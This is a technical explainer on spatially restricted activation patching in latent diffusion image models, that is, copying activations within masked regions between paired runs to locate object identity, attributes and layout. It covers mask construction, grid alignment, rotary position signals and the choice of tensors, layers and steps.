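# Spatially restricted activation patching in diffusion models: locating object identity, attributes and layout

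## What is patched, and what the method can show

Spatially restricted activation patching is a technique for studying how image generators work internally. A researcher runs a diffusion model twice, copies its internal numbers (activations) at chosen image locations from one run into the other, and checks how the finished image changes. Suppose one run produces a cat on a sofa and the other a dog on the same sofa. If copying the numbers from the cat's region turns the dog into a cat and leaves the sofa unchanged, those numbers carried information about the cat. Researchers use such experiments to find where a model represents an object's identity, its attributes (colour, material, style) and its placement in the scene.

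### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. In training it receives images mixed with random Gaussian noise in the proportion

noisy image = √α × clean image + √(1 − α) × noise

and learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The factor α falls towards zero as the noise level rises, so that at the far end nothing of the image remains. Generation runs the other way: a sampler starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted noise, over and over, until it arrives at a picture. One pass of this loop is a denoising step. Some models take fifty steps, and distilled ones manage with a few or even one. The early steps are the noisy ones and the late steps the nearly clean ones, although papers number them in both directions. Many recent models learn by flow matching, as Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels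 Draw The Whole Picture*, explain: the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image. The loop stays the same, and a patch enters it in the same way.

A latent diffusion model runs this loop on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels after the last step. Each cell of the grid is called a position. *Patch Explorer*, an interactive tool from 2025 by Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, relies on each position corresponding to a region of the output image. Without this correspondence, a mask drawn on a picture could not identify positions inside the model.

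The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns the words into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of one). Most samplers then strengthen the prompt's influence by classifier-free guidance. At every step they run the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

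A change that a patch makes only in the prompted pass is multiplied by 1 + g. If the patch makes the same change in both passes, the change cancels out of the difference between them, so it keeps its original size.

### Which activations have a place in the picture

The older denoiser design is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its grid in stages and then enlarges it again. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, including convolutional, self-attention and cross-attention layers, across a down-block, a mid-block and an up-block. Each layer outputs a feature map, a stack of activations with a height, a width and a number of channels. The map is coarsest in the middle of the network, where each position covers a larger part of the picture.

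Self-attention lets image positions draw information from one another, and cross-attention lets them draw it from the prompt. In cross-attention, each image position supplies a query Q, each text token supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position therefore receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. A spatial mask can select from this output because it has one vector per image position, but not from the keys and values, which have one entry per text token.

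A diffusion transformer replaces the convolutional U-Net with a transformer that processes the image as a sequence of tokens. According to *SODA* (2026), the model cuts an input of height H and width W into squares of p by p cells, which gives H/p × W/p image tokens. A latent of 128 by 128 cells with p = 2 becomes 4,096 tokens. Although the sequence is flat, each image token corresponds to one position in the grid.

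Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use joint attention, which processes text and image tokens in a single operation so that each kind can draw on the other. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) stress that the text vectors therefore no longer stay fixed through the network, because every layer changes them. The condition can also bypass attention through adaptive layer normalisation, in which the network computes a scale and a shift for each channel from the noise level and the condition. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives the formula. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that in DiT-XL, a transformer that generates images from class labels instead of prompts, the label reaches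 every patch separately by this route.

A regional mask misses any information about an object that the model holds in text tokens, because those tokens have no position in the image. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) gives a clear example from FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a model that can also work from a reference image. The instruction was to add a traffic cone, and the reference image showed a parking garage. Copying the text-token activations after the eighth double-stream block (these blocks process text and image in parallel) brought both the cone and the garage into the output. The text tokens had therefore taken in information about the garage from the reference image.

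### Activation patching and its masked form

Activation patching came to image models from research on language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and compares the outputs. The experimenter repeats this for each layer or component. The choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. In their example, the inputs are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, but does not find the parts that deal with English, since both sentences are English. This selectivity is an advantage over ablation, which sets activations to zero and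 so destroys everything they carried.

In an image model the run that supplies the activations is the source run and the run that receives them is the target run. The spatially restricted form adds a mask M, which is 1 at the positions to overwrite and 0 everywhere else:

new target = (1 − M) × target + M × source

The multiplication is elementwise, and M is broadcast over channels, meaning that all channels at a position share the same mask value. In a feature map of 32 by 32 positions with 640 channels, a mask covering 8 by 8 positions overwrites all 640 numbers at 64 of the 1,024 positions and leaves the rest of the map as the target run computed it. When M is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary whole-layer patching.

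Turri and colleagues use a narrower version, multiplying a mask over positions by a mask over channels so that only certain channels change within the chosen region. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use almost the same equation in *ActErase*, a method for removing unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5, but they replace the source activations with averaged ones and compute the mask from importance scores instead of using a hand-drawn region. They justify masking on the grounds that patching across whole feature maps often spoils unrelated content. However, no mask guarantees that the effects stay within the region, because the next attention layer can carry them elsewhere.

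### What whole-layer patching found

The studies that brought this kind of experiment to Stable Diffusion did not use a spatial mask. In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching from work on language models. They generated an image from a caption, then added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the subject word (such as the object's name or the artist's name) so that the new image no longer matched the caption. They then reran the corrupted model while restoring one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. To judge whether the restoration had worked, they used CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a text, with a threshold based on human ratings of a small validation set.

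Layers that could restore the image turned up throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up-block, and they differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colour or action, while a cross-attention layer in the mid-block mattered only for action. In the text encoder, only one such layer turned up, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In an appendix experiment, restoring one convolutional block in the down-block brought the object back even when noise replaced the entire caption in all later cross-attention layers. A single feature map, copied at every step, could therefore be enough to produce the object without further input from the text.

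A year later Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. Knowledge was again spread over the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, more thinly, in SDXL, where only about 5% of the layers were causal. DeepFloyd IF had no strong causal layer, and neither it nor SDXL had the single location in the text encoder. They therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which feeds a different prompt to a few adjacent cross-attention layers and leaves the original prompt in the rest. In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects; in DeepFloyd IF the location shifted with the prompt. Tracing tests which single layers can repair a damaged run, while LocoGen tests where a given attribute enters from the prompt, which in most of these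 models was a small group of layers.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) extended prompt swapping to diffusion transformers in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. They ranked the blocks of PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA by how strongly the relevant words influenced the image tokens, then gave the top-ranked blocks a prompt without those words. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, the intervention suppressed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than animals.

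The most precise localisation is of rendered text, the words that a model paints on a sign or a book cover. Staniszewski and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to write. In Stable Diffusion 3, they saved the text keys and values from one run and wrote them into the other, one layer at a time; in SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, they fed the other prompt directly to the layer. They then used text-recognition software to check which word appeared. Three of the 70 cross-attention layers in SDXL controlled the word, as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers contain 0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% of the models' parameters, respectively. When the copied prompt also described a different background, the word changed but the background stayed mostly the same.

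None of these findings is tied to a particular region of the image. The prompt swaps change the text input to a layer, which every image position uses at once. Zarei and colleagues average their scores over all image tokens before ranking the blocks, which removes any regional differences. Causal tracing does overwrite activations that have a spatial layout, but it does so across the full height and width. If a dog reappears in the image, the cause could therefore be the activations at the dog's own positions, those at the ground around it, or all of them together.

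Turri and colleagues compared patching with and without a spatial mask. They generated 3,515 pairs of images, each pair from the same initial noise but with different prompts, and copied up to 1,024 of the most active image channels in the middle layers from source to target. On FLUX.1-schnell, copying at all positions nearly reproduced the source image. On DINO-I, a similarity score where 100 means identical, the result scored 96.3 against the source and 3.1 against the target. With copying limited to a mask over the main subject, the scores were 42.4 and 47.5. Because the unmasked patch transferred nearly the whole image, its result can't be used to tell which positions carried the subject.

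### Presence, sufficiency and necessity

A regional patch can support claims of different strength, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The weakest is presence, meaning that the activations at a position contain information about the object. Evidence for presence can come from a patch that consistently shifts the target towards the source in the respect in which the two runs differ, or from reading the information out of the activations without intervening. Turri and colleagues sorted the image tokens of FLUX.2-klein into two groups using only 12 strongly active channels. The groups overlapped with an independently computed outline of the subject at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.2 for 12 weakly active channels. The outline can therefore be partly read from the strongly active channels, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it there.

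Copying activations from a run that has a feature into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce the feature. Copying in the opposite direction, from the run without the feature into the run that has it, tests whether the overwritten activations are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests are not symmetric, and their argument also applies to images. If a model draws a unicorn's horn only when the forehead positions and the text tokens both encode it, copying the forehead activations into a run of a plain horse produces no horn, even though they matter, while overwriting them in the unicorn run removes the horn. If either source is enough, overwriting the forehead activations leaves the horn in place because the text tokens still supply it, and only copying them into the horse run shows that they can produce it.

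Grabe and colleagues' interactive tool lets the user pick individual patches in the output of a cross-attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). Scaling the output of two heads in layer 9 to zero removed the horn from a unicorn and from other horned animals. Writing the output for the word "unicorn" into the relevant patches gave a Pegasus a horn. The first intervention bears on necessity and the second on sufficiency, but these are worked examples, not success rates over many prompts.

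Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a late layer has already benefited from everything the earlier layers did in the source run. In a diffusion model, that includes earlier attention to the rest of the source picture and, when the patch comes at a late step, all the denoising before it. A patch that turns a dog into a cat therefore shows that the copied activations were sufficient at that layer and step, given what the target run still supplied, but not that the cat originated there. A failed patch is also ambiguous. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace spread over many activations. The book recommends combining restoration with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states.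 For a regional patch, one such control is a mask of equal area somewhere else.

### Direct tests and evidence from editing

Few studies copy activations within a region to find out what that region holds. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) comes closest. Its benchmark, RIEBench, uses a segmentation model to outline the corresponding objects in a source and a target image, collects activations inside the source outline at intermediate layers of SDXL Turbo, and inserts them during the target run. It then measures how far the image has moved towards the requested change and how far it has departed from the original. Turri and colleagues use one procedure as both a test and an editing tool. They compare results with and without a mask, but do not compare the subject's mask with an equal-sized mask elsewhere. These studies and the interactive examples of Grabe and colleagues form a small body of direct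 evidence.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from methods designed to produce good images. *PreciseEdit* (2026), a one-step editing method, reports that confining a naive edit to a mask raised the fidelity of the unedited area from 20.13 to 27.78 decibels, while the match between the edited area and the prompt fell from 22.57 to 21.63. This is good evidence that masks protect backgrounds, but it is hardly any evidence about where the model stores an object. Sun and colleagues reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 665 to 6 across images generated from a standard set of prompts, but they patched all the feed-forward layers throughout denoising, so the result cannot isolate the effect of any one layer, step or region. *Stitch* (2025) generates each object inside its own bounding box, cuts out the object's latent tokens and combines them with background tokens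 for the remaining steps. This suggests that a partly formed object can survive transplantation. Measuring how much of the object comes from the transplanted tokens, and how much the later steps add from the prompt, would require a separate experiment in which the prompt no longer names the object.

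## Pairing two runs and drawing the mask

A patch can reveal only a difference between its two runs, so the runs usually differ in one word of the prompt, such as "cat" or "dog" in the sofa example, and share the same initial noise, sampler, number of steps and guidance strength. If the experimenter also changed the sofa or the art style, any of these differences could be the reason a patch altered the picture.

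### Why the runs share their noise

The initial noise strongly influences where objects end up. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) note in *Determinism of Randomness* that changing only the random seed can greatly change an image's composition. If the two runs started from different noise, the cat in the source might sit on the left of the sofa and the dog in the target on the right, so a mask over the cat would cover an empty cushion in the target. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and the two runs then need to share that noise too. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) use the same seed for both runs at every denoising step.

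Shared noise makes alignment more likely but does not guarantee it. With Google's Imagen model in 2022, Hertz and colleagues kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" in the prompt to other kinds of cake, and the structure of the new images was hardly related to that of the original. Even adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. Researchers still build pairs this way on newer transformers. In *FreeFlux*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generate two FLUX images in parallel from the same noise, one from a description and the other from that description with some words added.

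It also helps to choose two words with the same number of tokens. A word with more tokens doesn't change the image grid, but it shifts every later text token, so anyone who also wants to compare or patch text tokens must first work out which ones correspond.

Turri and colleagues randomly paired each of 703 prompts with five others, so the two images in a pair can differ in subject, setting and style at once. Researchers can use such pairs to measure how much a patch transfers overall, but not to determine which of these properties the copied positions held.

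### When the object moves or changes shape

Suppose the cat fills 24 columns and 32 rows of the latent, and the dog in the target is the same size but sits 8 columns further right. The two outlines share 512 positions and together cover 1,024. Their intersection over union, a standard measure of mask agreement that divides shared area by combined area, is therefore only 0.5.

A mask drawn around the cat would copy the whole cat but leave the last 8 columns of the dog, which might produce a cat with a dog's hindquarters. A mask drawn around the dog would leave out a third of the cat and copy 256 positions of sofa. The union of the outlines avoids both problems, but it covers a quarter of the latent and includes some background from the source run. None of these results would show that the cat's activations lacked information about the cat.

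Changes of shape cause a similar problem. A car fills its outline, but a bicycle has gaps that show the street behind it, so a tight bicycle mask would copy only scattered strips of a car.

The simplest remedy is to generate many pairs, keep those whose outlines agree, and report how many were discarded. Another is to force the layouts to match. Hertz and colleagues did this by inserting the source run's cross-attention maps into the target run. When they did so at every step with a bicycle as the source, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle. Forced alignment is therefore itself an intervention, and it can override the difference the experimenter wants to study.

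Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed the prompt partway through generation. Their Stable Diffusion runs began with "Two balls on the street" and switched to another noun after the first interval, which produced pyramids or mugs in the same layout as the balls. Such a pair is well aligned, but the two runs are identical until the switch, so a patch during those early steps would copy activations that the target already had.

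If the object has moved, the experimenter can match its parts instead of its coordinates. In *Training-Free Consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, Tewel, Kaduri and colleagues (2024) used diffusion features to match each position on a subject to the most similar position in another image, such as left eye to left eye. They then blended the self-attention outputs of the matched positions, but only inside the subject masks and where the similarity exceeded a threshold. They designed this method to draw the same character in several scenes. Using it as a test would add a source of error, since a transfer could fail because the matching was wrong.

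### Where the mask comes from

A box drawn by hand or proposed by a language model is available before generation begins, but the model may not put the object there. *Stitch* enforces its boxes by blocking attention during the first steps. Image positions inside a box cannot attend to those outside it, and the object's text and positions outside the box cannot attend to each other. Even a well-placed box includes background in its corners. An oval object that touches all four sides fills π/4 of the box, or about 79%, so about a fifth of the patch would come from the surroundings.

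Cross-attention maps record each word's weight at every position and become available at the first denoising step. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022) enlarged a word's maps to a common size, summed them over all layers and steps, and kept the pixels that reached a set fraction of the maximum. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion by comparing the resulting masks with hand-drawn outlines. At a threshold of 0.4, the mean intersection over union was 45.4 out of 100 across all countable nouns in images generated from ordinary photo captions, compared with 15.0 for random masks.

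Summing the maps over every step requires a finished run. Tewel and colleagues instead use the maps accumulated up to the current step. Wei and colleagues take the corresponding part of FLUX's joint attention at an early step, threshold it at 0.3, and keep the largest connected region. They then restart generation from the same seed using this mask. Some methods predict an object's mask from the early steps.

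These maps can miss parts of the object or spread beyond it. *SeeDiff* (2025), a method for producing segmentation masks, found that a map of 16 by 16 cells highlights only a few parts of the object and has no sharp boundary. *Dynamic Prompt Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes attention in Stable Diffusion v1.4 leaking onto the background and onto similar objects, so the map for "cat" may cover part of a neighbouring dog. A mask that includes part of the dog could invalidate a test of whether the cat's features lie at the cat's positions.

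Some words also have no usable region. Tang and colleagues found that the regions for punctuation and conjunctions covered 37–44% of the image on average. But "bald" mapped to the scalp and "angry" to the brow and frown, which could help in drawing masks for attributes.

Clustering groups positions by how similar their activations are, without starting from a word. Patashnik and colleagues averaged the self-attention maps over the steps, describing each position in the 32 by 32 grid by its links to all 1,024 positions. They then divided the positions with K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, and labelled each group with the noun whose cross-attention was strongest there. They did this late in the run because ordinary segmentation models do not work on noisy latents.

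How early one can cluster depends on how much of the picture has formed. In *ToMA*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) clustered SDXL's hidden states while it generated a tomato, and found coarse blocks in the early steps that gradually took on the tomato's outline. Too few clusters can merge an object with its surroundings, and too many can split it. Clusters of high-magnitude channels can also outline the main subject. However, any mask computed from activations risks being circular. Sun and colleagues, for example, select the positions where the source and target activations differ by more than a threshold. Patching those positions may change the image, but this can't show that the object's own region is special, because the experimenter selected the positions for being different.

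Segmenting the finished image usually gives the cleanest edges, but it requires a complete run before the patched one. The mask's quality also depends on the segmenter. In the 2022 comparison, three supervised segmenters scored between 74.4 and 79.4 on the 80 object classes they were trained on, well above the 53.7 that Tang and colleagues obtained from attention. On all nouns, the segmenters scored only between 22.6 and 24.1. Newer tools such as SAM 2, which RIEBench also uses, can outline an object from a few marked points instead of a class name. Wei and colleagues pick those points from a rough attention mask, so the word determines which object is outlined and the segmenter gives it a sharper edge.

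Even a perfect outline of the object in the finished image normally excludes its shadow and reflection, and it may not match the region the object occupied at an early, noisy step. For a first experiment, it is probably safest to segment both finished images and use the union of the two masks, provided the outlines agree well.

### Fitting the mask to the grid

A mask drawn on an image has to be scaled down to the resolution of the layer it will patch. For example, if a 512 by 512 image has a latent of 64 by 64 positions, each position corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels. An object 192 pixels wide and 256 high, aligned with the grid, covers 24 by 32 positions, or 768 of 4,096. At the 8 by 8 bottleneck of a U-Net, each cell corresponds to 64 by 64 pixels, and the object covers 3 by 4 cells, or 12 of 64, which is the same 18.75% share.

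If the object moves 24 pixels right and 24 down from that alignment, it still fits the latent grid exactly, because 24 is a multiple of 8, but it no longer fits the coarser grids.

| Grid | Pixels per cell side | Cells when aligned | Cells touched after the shift | Cells fully inside after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, 64 × 64 | 8 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| U-Net at 32 × 32, or transformer with 2 × 2 latent patches | 16 | 192 | 221 | 165 |
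| U-Net at 16 × 16 | 32 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| U-Net at 8 × 8 | 64 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

At the bottleneck, the rule for rounding the mask to whole cells substantially changes which area is patched. If the mask includes every cell the object touches, it has 20 cells, and 40% of the patched area is background. If it includes only cells wholly inside the object, it has 6 cells and misses half the object. Including cells that are more than half covered gives 11 cells, which is close to the object's true area of 12 but cuts off some edges. If a patch fails at the bottleneck but succeeds at a finer layer, the difference may therefore be due more to the masks than to the layers.

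Downsampling the mask distorts thin objects most. A pole 16 pixels wide and 256 high covers 2 by 32 latent positions if it is aligned with the grid. At the bottleneck it fills only a quarter of each cell it crosses, so the more-than-half rule removes it from the mask. Including every touched cell instead makes the mask four times as wide as the pole, or eight times if the pole straddles a grid line. A wire 6 pixels wide can disappear even from the mask at latent resolution, because it covers only 37.5% of each column if it straddles two evenly.

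A transformer has less of this problem because it usually keeps the same number of image tokens from the first block to the last, so one mask works for every layer. With patches of 2 by 2 latent cells, the 64 by 64 latent becomes 32 by 32 tokens, and the aligned object covers 12 by 16 of them, or 192 of 1,024. After the shift, including every token the object touches adds 15% to the area, compared with 67% at the U-Net's bottleneck. The pole covers exactly one token across its width when aligned, and half of each of two tokens when it straddles a boundary.

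Each token still corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels in larger pictures. Wei and colleagues give 64 by 64 tokens for a FLUX image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The 192 by 256 pixel object therefore covers 192 tokens again, but they make up only 4.7% of the total.

### Four ways to place the patch

The simplest design is a same-place swap, which copies activations from the source's object region to the same positions in the target. If a dog on a sofa becomes a cat and the sofa doesn't change, that is clear evidence that the copied activations are sufficient to produce the cat. If the dog takes on the cat's colour but keeps its own shape, the region carried the colour, and the shape was either already set or came from elsewhere. An unchanged dog is harder to interpret, because the region may have held little information about the animal, or later layers may have rebuilt the dog from the prompt.

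Wei and colleagues use a version of the same-place swap to replace backgrounds. They copy the source's attention values inside the object mask at all 57 FLUX layers and redraw the rest from a new prompt, which preserves the object. This evidence comes from an editing method that patches every layer, so it does not show which layer the object depends on.

An inverse mask copies everything except the object. In a well-matched pair, the sofa looks almost the same in both runs, so the visible background is unlikely to change the animal. If the dog still turns into a cat, the positions around the animal must have carried information about it, perhaps because earlier attention layers had spread it there. If the dog remains, the surroundings were not enough to replace it. The inverse mask is most useful alongside the same-place swap. If each patch produces the cat on its own, the model holds the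 information in both regions. If neither does, the text tokens are a likely place to look, or the change may require patching both regions together.

*FreeFlux* uses an inverse mask in an editing example. To add an object to a picture, Wei and colleagues first copied the source's keys and values at every image position in the layers most dependent on position. The new object sometimes failed to appear, so they left its intended region out of the copy, and they report that this fixed the problem. The result suggests that the object needed its own keys and values at its own positions, at least in those layers.

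Exchanging two objects requires only one prompt. Suppose an image shows a red cube on the left and a blue ball on the right. The experimenter saves the activations, then repeats the run with the same prompt and noise, swapping the activations in the two objects' regions. If the objects trade places, the swapped activations carried their identity. If only the colours trade places, something else fixed the shapes, such as earlier steps or the positions themselves. If the picture stays the same, the prompt and the surroundings may have restored the original arrangement. Because both runs use the same prompt, differences in wording cannot explain a change. The two masks must have the same size and shape, which usually means including some background around the smaller object.

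A displaced patch writes the source region to a different place in the target. With a shift s, each position p in the moved mask receives the source activation from p − s. If a cat appears at the new place, the source activations can produce a cat away from their original location. The target's own dog will normally remain where it was, since the patch doesn't overwrite it. A faint, broken or missing cat may mean that the activations carried too little information or that they were tied to the old location.

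The main evidence for displacement comes from Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025). In *Personalize Anything for Free with Diffusion Transformer*, they recover image tokens from a photograph of a subject and write them into a new generation through a shifted mask. In transformers, the subject reappeared faithfully at the chosen place, while the same replacement in a U-Net produced blurred edges and artefacts. For this demonstration, they repeated the replacement throughout denoising. A region that receives the subject's tokens at every step will tend to show the subject, so the result is better evidence of how well transplanted tokens fit their new surroundings than of where the model first forms an identity.

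### Position signals in a displaced patch

Transformers need an explicit signal for position, because attention by itself ignores the order of its tokens. Many recent ones use rotary position embedding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is then

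score = qᵀ R(n − m) k

where R is a rotation. As *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) explains, the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their separate positions. Image models apply the same idea to rows and columns.

The position encoded in a displaced patch depends on which activation the experimenter copies. Suppose a token moves from column 20 to column 40. If the patch copies its hidden state before the layer computes queries and keys, the model applies the rotation for column 40, so attention from column 41 correctly reflects a distance of one column. If the patch copies the key after rotation, the key still has the angle for column 20, so attention from column 41 reflects a distance of 21 columns. The experimenter can correct this by rotating the key a further 20 columns. Values need no correction because the model rotates only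 queries and keys. Wei and colleagues use value replacement when they move objects.

Copying before the rotation does not always remove information about the original position. Stable Diffusion 3 adds its position signal only at the input, and hidden states can carry that signal into later layers, so a hidden state moved to a new place may still encode its old one. FLUX rotates queries and keys in every self-attention layer, but a moved hidden state from a later layer can also encode its old position because it includes what earlier layers gathered from particular places.

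Layers also differ in how much they depend on position. Wei and colleagues generated 250 FLUX images, then regenerated them while removing or shifting the rotation of the keys in one layer at a time. Changing layer 0 had almost no effect. Changing layer 2 damaged the image badly, and shifting the keys by 20 columns produced stripes. The effect had no simple relation to depth. They suspect that layer 2 looks up content by absolute position, but the test cannot establish this. Shifting the keys but not the queries changes the distance between every query and every image key, so it would cause the same kind of damage in a layer where positions attend mainly to themselves or their neighbours.

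Absolute position can still affect attention through the text tokens. FLUX gives them all the coordinates (0, 0), so the offset between an image token and the text is the image token's own location. If a key is moved but keeps its old rotation, attention from the text tokens will also be computed as if the key were at its old location.

Feng and colleagues measured how strongly matching coordinates attract attention. They placed a reference image's tokens beside those of the image being generated, and both sets kept their original coordinates. Each generated token gave an average attention of 0.4294 to the reference token at the same coordinates, compared with 0.0522 in a U-Net, and a ghost of the reference subject appeared in the output. When they set all the reference coordinates to (0, 0), or moved them beyond the edge of the image, the model made almost no use of the reference and lost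 the subject's identity, although the tokens' content was unchanged. A displaced patch with the wrong coordinates could therefore fail even if it contains everything needed to draw the object.

A U-Net has no such coordinates to correct. Its convolutions apply the same weights everywhere, but at the border they use padding, usually zeros, in place of missing neighbours. Features near the border can therefore differ from those in the middle, and later layers can spread that difference inwards. A patch moved from the edge to the centre may carry the difference with it. The U-Net also shrinks its grid in stages, so a displacement fits every grid down to 8 by 8 only if it is a multiple of 64 pixels, compared with 16 for the transformer in the example above.

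Feng and colleagues attribute the U-Net's blurred edges to convolutions that bind texture to position. The seam at the mask's edge could also contribute, since convolutions there mix source and target activations that never occurred together. Patching the same region without moving it also creates a seam. If that produces a clean object and the displaced patch does not, position signals become the more likely cause, although the new surroundings may still contribute.

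## Choosing what to overwrite, in which layers and at which steps

After preparing a matched pair of runs and a mask that fits the grid, the experimenter must choose which tensor (array of activations) to overwrite, in which layer, and at which denoising steps.

### The procedure

Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026), in *Meltdown*, give full pseudocode for patching a diffusion transformer without a mask. With a mask M, a layer L and a set J of steps to patch, the procedure becomes:

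1. Fix the sampler, the number of steps N and the guidance strength. Draw one initial noise z.
2. Run the source prompt from z. At every step j in J, save the chosen tensor at layer L as source[j]. Decode the source image.
3. Run the target prompt from the same z without a patch. Save the latent before each step and decode the target image.
4. Check that step j has the same noise level in both runs.
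5. Attach a hook to layer L (a function that the software calls whenever the layer runs, and that can replace the layer's output).
6. Run the target prompt from z again. At each step j in J, the hook returns (1 − M) × current + M × source[j]. At all other steps it returns the current value.
7. Let the remaining layers compute from the changed tensor, apply guidance, and let the sampler produce the next latent.
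8. After step N, remove the hook, decode the patched image and compare it with the source and target images.
9. Repeat steps 2 and 5 to 8 for other layers and other sets J.

Writing the target's own saved activations back into it is a quick test of the code, because the image should not change.

The check on noise levels matters because activations change scale during denoising. According to *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, the largest activations grow steadily as the noise level falls and barely change with the prompt. An activation copied from a late step into an early one would therefore have the wrong size, and the damage could look like a failed transfer. If the two runs use different numbers of steps, the experimenter has to match steps by noise level instead of step number.

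The patch can also overwrite the activations only partly. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for interpreting image generators, treats the strength of an intervention and its schedule over steps as separate settings. For a patch of strength λ, the hook returns current + λ × M × (source − current), so λ = 1 gives the full overwrite.

### What to overwrite

Each transformer block adds an update to a running state, which researchers call the residual stream:

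state after block = state before block + update

Patching the state and patching the update are different experiments, because the update at one position can depend on every other position and on the prompt.

| Tensor overwritten in the mask | Question the patch addresses |
|---|---|
| Noisy latent | Does the picture formed so far in this region survive the remaining steps under the target prompt? |
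| Residual stream | Is the information present at these positions by this depth? |
| A block's update | Does this block add the information? |
| Attention queries | Does it matter where these positions gather information from? |
| Attention keys | Does it matter how strongly other positions draw on this region? |
| Attention values | Does it matter what other positions receive from this region? |
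| One attention head's output | Is this head's contribution enough? |
| A subset of channels | Which part of each vector carries the information? |

Plattner and colleagues' study of WaLa, a diffusion transformer that reconstructs a 3D surface from scattered points, illustrates the difference between the stream and an update. WaLa produced a sphere when given 400 points spread evenly over a sphere, but produced about a hundred disconnected pieces when they shifted the points slightly along the surface. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one at all positions, testing 19 activations in each of 32 blocks at each of 8 steps.

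At the first step, copying the residual stream restored the sphere at every depth from the input of block 4 onwards. Among the activations inside the blocks, only the cross-attention output of block 4 restored it. The stream patches show that the decisive information was present from that depth on, but not which layer supplied it.

In the reverse test, Plattner and colleagues copied activations from the faulty run into a healthy one. The faulty cross-attention output left the sphere whole, but the faulty residual stream after block 4 damaged it. Replacing the cross-attention output was enough to repair the failing run but not to break the healthy one, which still received healthy input in all its other layers and steps.

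They also narrowed the successful patch from the whole cross-attention output to its components along the directions in which the healthy and faulty versions differed most. Patching five directions never restored the sphere, patching 10 restored it for 76 of 100 random seeds, and patching 20 restored it for all 100. The channel masks of Turri and colleagues narrow a patch in a similar way.

For image models, *One-Step is Enough* works with block updates to find what each block contributes. One of its baselines subtracts the target's saved update inside the target's mask and adds the source's saved update inside the source's mask. If the masks coincide and the target's current update still equals its saved one, this is the same as overwriting the target's update with the source's inside the mask. The baseline was highly effective, although sparse autoencoder features did better in eight of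 nine edit categories.

In self-attention, each query affects only its own position, so overwriting the queries in the mask changes the layer's output only at the masked positions. Overwriting the keys or values there can change the output at every position that attends to the region, so the patch can affect positions outside the mask within the same layer.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that cross-attention brings in meaning and composition from the prompt, while self-attention deals more with spatial layout. This is a common rule of thumb for which kind of attention to try first, but it is only a starting point, since the 2023 causal tracing of Stable Diffusion found that a self-attention layer mattered for style.

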